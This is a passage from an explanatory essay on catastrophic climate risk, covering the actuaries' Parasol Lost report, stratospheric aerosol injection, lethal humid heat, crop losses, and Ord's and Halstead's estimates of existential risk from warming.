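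The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Parasol Lost* (2026) reviews climate sensitivity and argues that policymakers may have underestimated the pace of warming. Its lead author, Sandy Trust, compares inaction on climate with the 2008 financial crisis and blames "an over reliance on benign risk model results". The parasol of the title is air pollution, which the institute estimates hides about 0.5 °C of warming. The central estimate of aerosol forcing implies a similar figure (0.96 W/m² × 1.8/3.93, or 0.44 °C). However, standard projections already assume that the air becomes cleaner, so losing this cooling adds danger only if aerosols have hidden more warming than the central estimate.

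*Parasol Lost* (2026), the Canada Climate Law Initiative's summary of the report, repeats its warning that without action, warming will probably reach 2 °C before 2050. That would not require high climate sensitivity. Human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025, and at the present rate of 0.27 °C per decade it would pass 2 °C in about 2048.

The reports' most useful contribution is a different way to set policy, by choosing an acceptable chance of ruin and limiting emissions to stay within it. Similarly, European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in a given year, rather than weigh the harm of its bankruptcy against the cost of avoiding it. Applying the 1-in-200 standard to climate sensitivity would mean preparing for about 5.3 °C on the 2026 evidence or 6.6 °C on the 2020 evidence, if λ is roughly normally distributed. This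 approach avoids assigning a utility to catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide what counts as ruin, and it ignores how much safety costs.

### Cutting emissions as insurance

People buy fire insurance although the premium exceeds the expected loss, and the invented society at the start of this section would do the same. But nobody could compensate the whole world after a climate catastrophe. Emission cuts instead make the catastrophe less likely, much as a sprinkler system does for a serious fire. With the 2026 range for sensitivity, for example, stabilising greenhouse gases at 600 ppm instead of 800 ppm lowers the chance of more than 6 °C of warming from 5% to 0.4%. Unlike an insurance premium, money spent on emission cuts also reduces the likely damage.

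How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of extreme warming depends heavily on the damage function. In the two-case example, lowering the chance of 6 °C from 3% to 0.5% is worth about 2.5% of future consumption with the steep function and 0.2% with the standard one. For comparison, Weitzman noted that the United States was already spending about 3% of its national income on a clean environment.

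Pindyck adds that climate is only one of several possible catastrophes, alongside pandemics and nuclear terrorism. If society would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of twelve such threats, it cannot pay 120% to avoid them all. That is a good reason to compare the threats and spend first where each dollar reduces the most risk. Weitzman argued that climate would rank high because a catastrophic asteroid impact was thousands of times less likely than extreme warming. He based that ratio on a 1% chance of 20 °C of warming, which the evidence no longer supports, so the case for a high ranking now depends on severe damage at much lower temperatures.

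Waiting to learn how sensitive the climate is before acting would save money if the sensitivity turned out to be low. But the experiments by Bauer and colleagues suggest that although temperature records would determine TCR by mid-century, they might not reveal a high ECS even by 2100. By then much of the CO2 would already be in the air, and no one can yet remove it cheaply on a large scale.

### Reflecting sunlight

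Weitzman also wanted serious research into a faster remedy. Aircraft could spread sulphur compounds in the stratosphere, where they would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions do the same, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. The idea is gaining attention among risk specialists, and *Parasol Lost* is the first of the actuaries' reports to give it a whole section, according to a mailing-list post by Simmens (2026), *Latest report from Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and Exeter university*.

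According to the energy equation, reflecting 1 W/m² of sunlight eventually cools the planet by 1/|λ|, which is 0.7 °C if λ is −1.4 and 1.25 °C if λ is −0.8. Each watt has a larger effect on a more sensitive planet, so reflecting sunlight works best in the cases that people fear most. It also works within a year or two, while emission cuts take decades to have much effect.

Droplets injected into the stratosphere to offset warming fall out within a couple of years, so somebody would have to keep replacing them for as long as CO2 stayed high, possibly for centuries. Offsetting 2 W/m² of forcing would hold back about 0.9 °C of warming on the timescale of TCR. If a war or a political dispute stopped the flights, most of that warming would return within a decade or two, on top of the warming already under way. Ecosystems and farmers would then have less time to adapt than if the injections had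 never started.

Less sunlight would also reduce average evaporation and rainfall, and could shift the monsoons that billions of people depend on. Sulphur droplets damage the ozone layer, and the sea would keep getting more acidic because the CO2 would still be there. One country could start alone, and its neighbours might blame it for the next drought. The apparent safety could also weaken support for cutting emissions, which would leave more warming to offset.

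Reflecting sunlight would not fully guard against every extreme either. CO2 also thins stratocumulus clouds directly, so a planet with 1,500 ppm of CO2 and artificially dimmed sunlight could still lose some of them. Whoever was dimming the sunlight would then have to offset that loss too.

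## What extreme warming would do to humanity's long-run prospects

Above about 3 °C of warming, economic damage functions are mostly guesswork. Research on the human body and on harvests gives better evidence of what extreme warming would do, although little of it covers warming above 4 °C. Whether people could recover also matters to anyone who gives weight to the distant future.

### Lethal humid heat

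A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat, which has to leave through the skin. In hot air, only evaporating sweat can remove it, and sweat evaporates slowly when the air is humid. The wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, reflects both heat and humidity. It equals the ordinary temperature in saturated air and is much lower in dry air.

Sherwood and Huber (2010) argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* that nobody could survive long periods at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin has to be at 35 °C or below for heat to flow outwards. Above that wet-bulb temperature, the skin cannot lose heat, however much wind or water there is.

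They then checked how close the present climate comes to this limit. In six-hourly weather data for 1999–2008, the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31 °C, and its yearly peak over land was most often 26 or 27 °C. The peaks stay this low because deserts are hotter but dry, and warm, humid air sets off storms that cool the ground. In a climate model run with different amounts of CO2, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the planet as a whole. Some places would therefore pass 35 °C after about 7 °C of global warming, and the places where most people now live would pass it after 11 to 12 °C.

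Sherwood and Huber counted warming from their own decade, when the planet was already nearly 1 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The table applies their ratio to warming since pre-industrial times.

| Global warming | Most common yearly peak on land (wet-bulb) | Highest peaks (wet-bulb) |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.9 °C (1999–2008) | 26–27 °C | 30–31 °C |
| 4 °C | 28–29 °C | 32–33 °C |
| 6 °C | 30–31 °C | 34–35 °C |
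| 10 °C | 33–34 °C | 37–38 °C |

The 35 °C limit is generous because it applies to a naked person resting in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. Physiologists at Penn State University tested young, healthy volunteers in a chamber and found that their core temperature began to climb without levelling off at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in warm, humid air and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air, according to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities*. For a lightly dressed young adult in the shade with little air movement, *How hot is too hot for people?* gives an air temperature limit of 39.5 °C at 50% humidity (a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.5 °C).

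After roughly six hours above this threshold, even a healthy adult at rest faces a growing risk of serious illness or death. *Why not 35 C* notes that the volunteers were not used to heat, so people in hot countries may cope somewhat better, while older people cope worse. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* calculates survival limits of 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones, depending on the conditions. But three of the four models compared in *HomoTherm* put the limit above 37 °C for a person who can sweat freely. The fourth model fixes skin temperature at 35 °C, whereas the HomoTherm model lets core and skin temperatures rise. The survival limit is therefore still in dispute, and the laboratory threshold is a better guide to when ordinary life outdoors becomes dangerous.

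Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, applied the laboratory limits to climate projections and the population projected for 2050. They estimated that people would spend a combined 86 billion hours a year above those limits at 2 °C of warming, 350 billion at 3 °C and 1,080 billion at 4 °C. With the old 35 °C limit, the figure at 4 °C would be under 6 billion.

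At 4 °C of warming, 2.7 billion people would face at least a week of dangerous heat each year, counting eight hours of it as a day, and 1.5 billion would face at least a month. Delhi would have about 560 hours of dangerous heat a year, Chicago about 30, and the port of Al Hudaydah in Yemen 2,400, or 300 eight-hour days.

The study only covers warming up to 4 °C. The table above suggests that the worst hours of the year in a typical place outside the high latitudes would be at about the laboratory limit with 6 °C of warming and well beyond it with 10 °C.

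Air conditioning could keep many people alive. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out that a single threshold can overstate the danger because people already live in harsh climates with the help of technology. But Sherwood and Huber doubt that billions of poor people could afford air conditioning. It would not protect livestock or outdoor workers, and a power cut during a heatwave could kill everyone who depended on it.

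### Crops and habitable land

Harvests would suffer well before the heat became lethal to people. According to a study cited in *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the chance that output from the four leading maize regions falls by more than 10% in any given year is 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C.

That does not mean famine in 86% of years, because countries hold stocks of grain and could feed less maize to animals, which eat much of the world's supply. John Halstead, who reviewed climate change in 2022 for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, cites projections in which the average person eats more than today even at 4 °C, because farming keeps improving. Both findings could be correct, since the projections describe averages over decades. A world with plenty of food on average could still have bad years in which poor countries could not afford enough.

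Evidence for higher temperatures is much weaker. A 2023 study led by Richards estimated about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100 if warming reached 8 to 12 °C or more. The forum comment *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* objects that the study held cropland area fixed. That is a serious flaw because warming would lengthen growing seasons in Canada and Siberia, although the soils there are often poor. Warming of 8 °C or more by 2100 is also far outside every current scenario.

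Sherwood and Huber estimate that 10 °C of warming would nearly halve the area of habitable land. In economic models of the time, the damage was 10 to 30% of world output, which is hard to reconcile with losing that much land. Sherwood and Huber thought eventual warming of 12 °C was possible because burning all the fossil fuel could cause 2.75 doublings of CO2, and each doubling might cause 4.5 °C of warming. With the 2026 median sensitivity of 2.8 °C, the same calculation gives 7.7 °C. Halstead estimates about 7 °C from burning all recoverable fossil fuel, with a one-in-six chance of more than 9.5 °C. Warming of 10 °C would therefore require both a near-total failure to limit emissions and a higher climate sensitivity than expected.

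Kemp and colleagues note that researchers rarely study these conditions. The IPCC has found few quantitative estimates of the total damage at 3 °C or more. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 discussed the more extreme effects, such as famine or conflict.

### Extinction, collapse and disasters people recover from

"Catastrophe" can mean outcomes with vastly different effects on the future. Kemp and colleagues define global decimation as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. They use "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25%. They define societal collapse as the breakup or failure of states, along with a rapid and lasting loss of much of a society's capital and identity.

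Even catastrophic harm from extreme warming would not have to be permanent. If 90% of people died, about 800 million would remain, more than were alive in 1700. Whether their descendants could rebuild is a separate question from how many people died. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Extinction would do this, and so would a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

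Heat alone is very unlikely to cause extinction. Even with 10 °C of warming, about half of today's habitable land would stay below the 35 °C wet-bulb limit. In Sherwood and Huber's simulation of about that much warming, peak wet-bulb temperatures in Siberia were higher than anything in the tropics today. But the worst heat is seasonal, and a few million people with shelter and electricity could survive it. Mammals lived through the early Eocene, when the planet was perhaps 10 °C hotter than now, though many were much smaller, possibly because small bodies lose heat more easily.

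Crop failure would be a more plausible direct route to extinction than heat, because it could reach people in places that stay cool. To kill everyone, warming would have to end farming on every continent and stop people from growing food indoors or by other means. Gradual warming would also give survivors time to move their farms. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and could not get it above 1 in 100,000 for all time.

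### Indirect routes

Most writers who think climate change could threaten civilisation think it would do so less directly. Kemp and colleagues expect the main causes of death to be famine, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other animals. These can trigger one another. After a bad harvest, governments may ban food exports, which raises prices abroad, and a weak government that cannot feed its cities may fall. People then leave, which strains neighbouring countries.

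Kemp and colleagues mapped places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, which now cover 0.8% of the land and are home to about 30 million people. By 2070, in a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, about 2 billion people would live in such places. Many of the affected countries already have unstable governments.

Climate change could also make other disasters worse. Kemp and colleagues call this latent risk, meaning damage that a society can manage in good times but not while recovering from, say, a nuclear war. Using aircraft to spread sunlight-reflecting particles and cool the planet could add a risk of this kind, since a war or pandemic that stopped the flights would bring rapid warming on top of the original disaster.

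Halstead thinks these routes are real but weak. So far, poverty and weak states have done much more than climate to cause civil wars. The most likely link is damage to farming, mainly in poor countries. For climate to threaten humanity, a civil conflict would have to grow into a war between major powers. Halstead finds this more plausible for India and Pakistan, or India and China, than for the United States and Russia or China, and thinks other causes of war matter more in every case.

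Nobody can quantify these chains well, because no modern society has experienced warming of 4 °C or more, and earlier societies destroyed by drought had neither world trade nor nuclear weapons. People's responses can also either contain a crisis or spread it. Errors multiply along the chain. If the probability of each of five steps is uncertain by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243 (3⁵) when all the errors go the same way, and typically by a factor of about 12 when they are independent.

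Warming can also matter more by slightly raising a larger danger than through the chain itself. Suppose that war has a 1% chance of permanently ruining civilisation this century. Raising that chance by a tenth would add 1 in 1,000, while raising it by a thousandth would add 1 in 100,000. Ord and Halstead disagree by about this much, and existing research on conflict is not enough to tell which increase is closer to the truth.

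### Are catastrophic outcomes underexplored?

Kemp and colleagues do not estimate the probability of collapse or extinction. They argue that researchers should study both, for four reasons:

- climate change has contributed to the fall of past societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions;
- it could set off other disasters, such as war or epidemics;
- many smaller stresses could combine into a failure of the whole system;
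- it could stop humanity from recovering from some other disaster.

They also blame habits of research. International targets have drawn attention to 1.5 and 2 °C, and climate scientists tend to avoid sounding alarmist.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study catastrophe but deny that they neglect it. The most extreme emissions scenarios accounted for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. The projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat rests on SSP3-7.0, a scenario with heavy coal use and no climate policy, which Burgess and colleagues consider implausible. In the middle scenario they prefer, economic damage in 2100 is about 2 to 15% of world output, and income per person more than doubles in most countries even on pessimistic assumptions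 about growth. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can do harm, as when forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

In Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Reply to Burgess et al*, the Climate Endgame team answers that a scenario with high emissions is not a study of catastrophe. High warming could also follow from moderate emissions if the planet responds strongly or if emissions last longer. And catastrophe could begin at modest warming, because the outcome depends on five things: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, how fragile societies are and how people react. If each had a 99% chance of not ending in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe overall would be

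1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

This shows how small risks add up, but it is not evidence that the risk is 5%. The 1% for each layer is an assumption, and the sum treats a bad result in any one layer as enough to cause catastrophe. But high emissions cannot ruin a society unless the planet warms and the warming does great harm. If catastrophe required all five layers to go wrong, and they were independent, its chance would be 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The real structure is somewhere between these cases, and the layers are linked, so neither number is a very useful estimate.

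Later evidence supports Burgess and colleagues on emissions, since the newest scenarios have dropped the old extreme. It also puts the chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C nearer 2 to 5% than the 18% Kemp and colleagues cited. But Kemp and colleagues define extreme climate change as 3 °C or more by 2100. Carbon Brief's central projection for frozen policies is 2.9 °C, so the chance of reaching 3 °C on that path is nearly even. The chance is lower but still real in the projections by Cooper and colleagues, which for a similar path have a median of 2.5 °C in 2081–2100 and a 90% range that reaches 3.2 °C. Because 3 °C is still possible on these paths and few studies look closely at 3 or 4 °C, the case for more research doesn't depend on the old scenarios.

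### Ord's and Halstead's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. This estimate covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. It is a personal judgement, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that it is meant to "show the right order of magnitude".

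Ord has since said, in *The Precipice Revisited*, that the risk is lower because much of it came from the worst cases, and both ways of reaching them have become less likely. Emissions are heading between the two lower paths of the four that climate modellers used at the time. The IPCC has narrowed its likely range for sensitivity, which makes very high values less probable.

Ord gives no new estimate of the risk. If the risk were proportional to the chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C, it would have fallen about fivefold, to roughly 1 in 5,000, because that chance has dropped from 10.6% to about 2% at 700 ppm. But some of the risk may come from lower temperatures, where the evidence has moved toward greater risk. Kemp and colleagues point out that each IPCC assessment has found serious risks at lower temperatures than the one before. Ord's update covers emissions and sensitivity but not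 damage.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of Ord's original figure. Halstead struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000 on any assumptions. Apart from lower emissions and the weak link to great-power war, the main reasons are:

- average living standards will probably keep rising, because most models put the damage from 4 °C at around 5% of world output;
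- hot periods since the Cretaceous, which began 145 million years ago, have not caused ecological disasters, even when the planet was more than 10 °C hotter than now.

The first argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Halstead says, those models leave out tipping points and conflict, and most of them leave out slower economic growth. A catastrophe would happen through these effects. The second argument is good evidence that warming would not kill all large animals, but no society of 8 billion people who depend on a handful of crops existed in those ancient climates.

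A researcher can estimate that warming poses a low existential risk and still consider it harmful. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that the distant future should be a main moral priority), complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that the longtermist literature leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis", but Halstead calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world. The argument is that an extra dollar or researcher would do more good on engineered viruses, advanced AI or nuclear war, because far fewer people work on those threats.

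### When the calculation itself might be wrong

A very low calculated risk has a weakness that a moderate one does not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

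Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had said 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly change the estimate.

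A 1 in 1,000 chance that a paper is flawed is an optimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model that applies it, and the calculation separately for flaws.

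They consider two objections. The first is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean the risk is lower than reported. That is true in general, but when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The second is that no argument is certain, so some doubt always remains. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both would have to be flawed.

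Runaway warming is a good case for this method. Most calculations, taken literally, give a zero chance that CO2 from fossil fuels would evaporate the oceans. But such calculations have been wrong before. Goldblatt argued that CO2 was unlikely to cause a runaway even in principle, and within a year he and other colleagues found that enough of it could. The theory of a ceiling on thermal emission survived, but some inputs to the calculation changed.

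There are now three largely separate reasons to think people are unlikely to cause runaway warming. It does not occur in detailed climate models at the CO2 concentrations people are likely to reach. The Earth kept its oceans in the Eocene, when CO2 was equivalent to as much as 1,650 ppm under today's Sun. And Halstead estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain only 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning 3 trillion would raise CO2 to roughly 900 to 1,400 ppm, which is within the Eocene range.

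A runaway would require the models and the inference from the Eocene to be badly wrong, and people to burn far more fossil fuel than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20. Multiplied together, they give 1 in 20,000. Even then a runaway would not be certain, and if it followed in one such case in a hundred, its chance would be 1 in 2 million. These inputs are guesses, but the result would have to be hundreds of times too low for a runaway to account for much of a 1 in 1,000 risk.

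The same argument has more force against Halstead's 1 in 100,000, which rests on a chain of judgements about politics and war. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the reasoning is seriously flawed and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00101

or about 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's original figure. If the risk given a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 2 in 100,000. Nearly everything depends on how dangerous the world would be if Halstead were wrong, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. A risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 is about as precise as the evidence allows.

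### How long the heat would last

Most disasters end within years or decades, but extreme warming would last much longer. Unless people removed CO2 from the air, its concentration would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to its natural level. The sea responds more slowly than the air, and Halstead expects it to rise by about 75 cm this century on current policies and by about 10 metres over 10,000 years.

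This persistence makes collapse more dangerous. Survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war would have to rebuild in a hotter world with shifting coasts and less reliable harvests, possibly for hundreds of generations. Recovery seems less likely at 6 °C of warming than in today's climate.

Even without a collapse, how long warming lasts matters to people who value future generations' welfare as much as their own. If warming reduced every generation's welfare by 1% for 10,000 years, the undiscounted losses would add up to 100 years' worth of welfare. At a discount rate of 2% a year, they would add up to half a year's worth. The 1% is probably too high for the later millennia, because people would have had a long time to move and adapt.

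These lasting losses can be as large as the expected loss from a small risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is also an expected loss of 100 years of humanity's future. If it would survive for 100 million years, a one in a million chance gives the same expected loss. The longer the assumed future, the more a small risk of extinction outweighs the certain harm.
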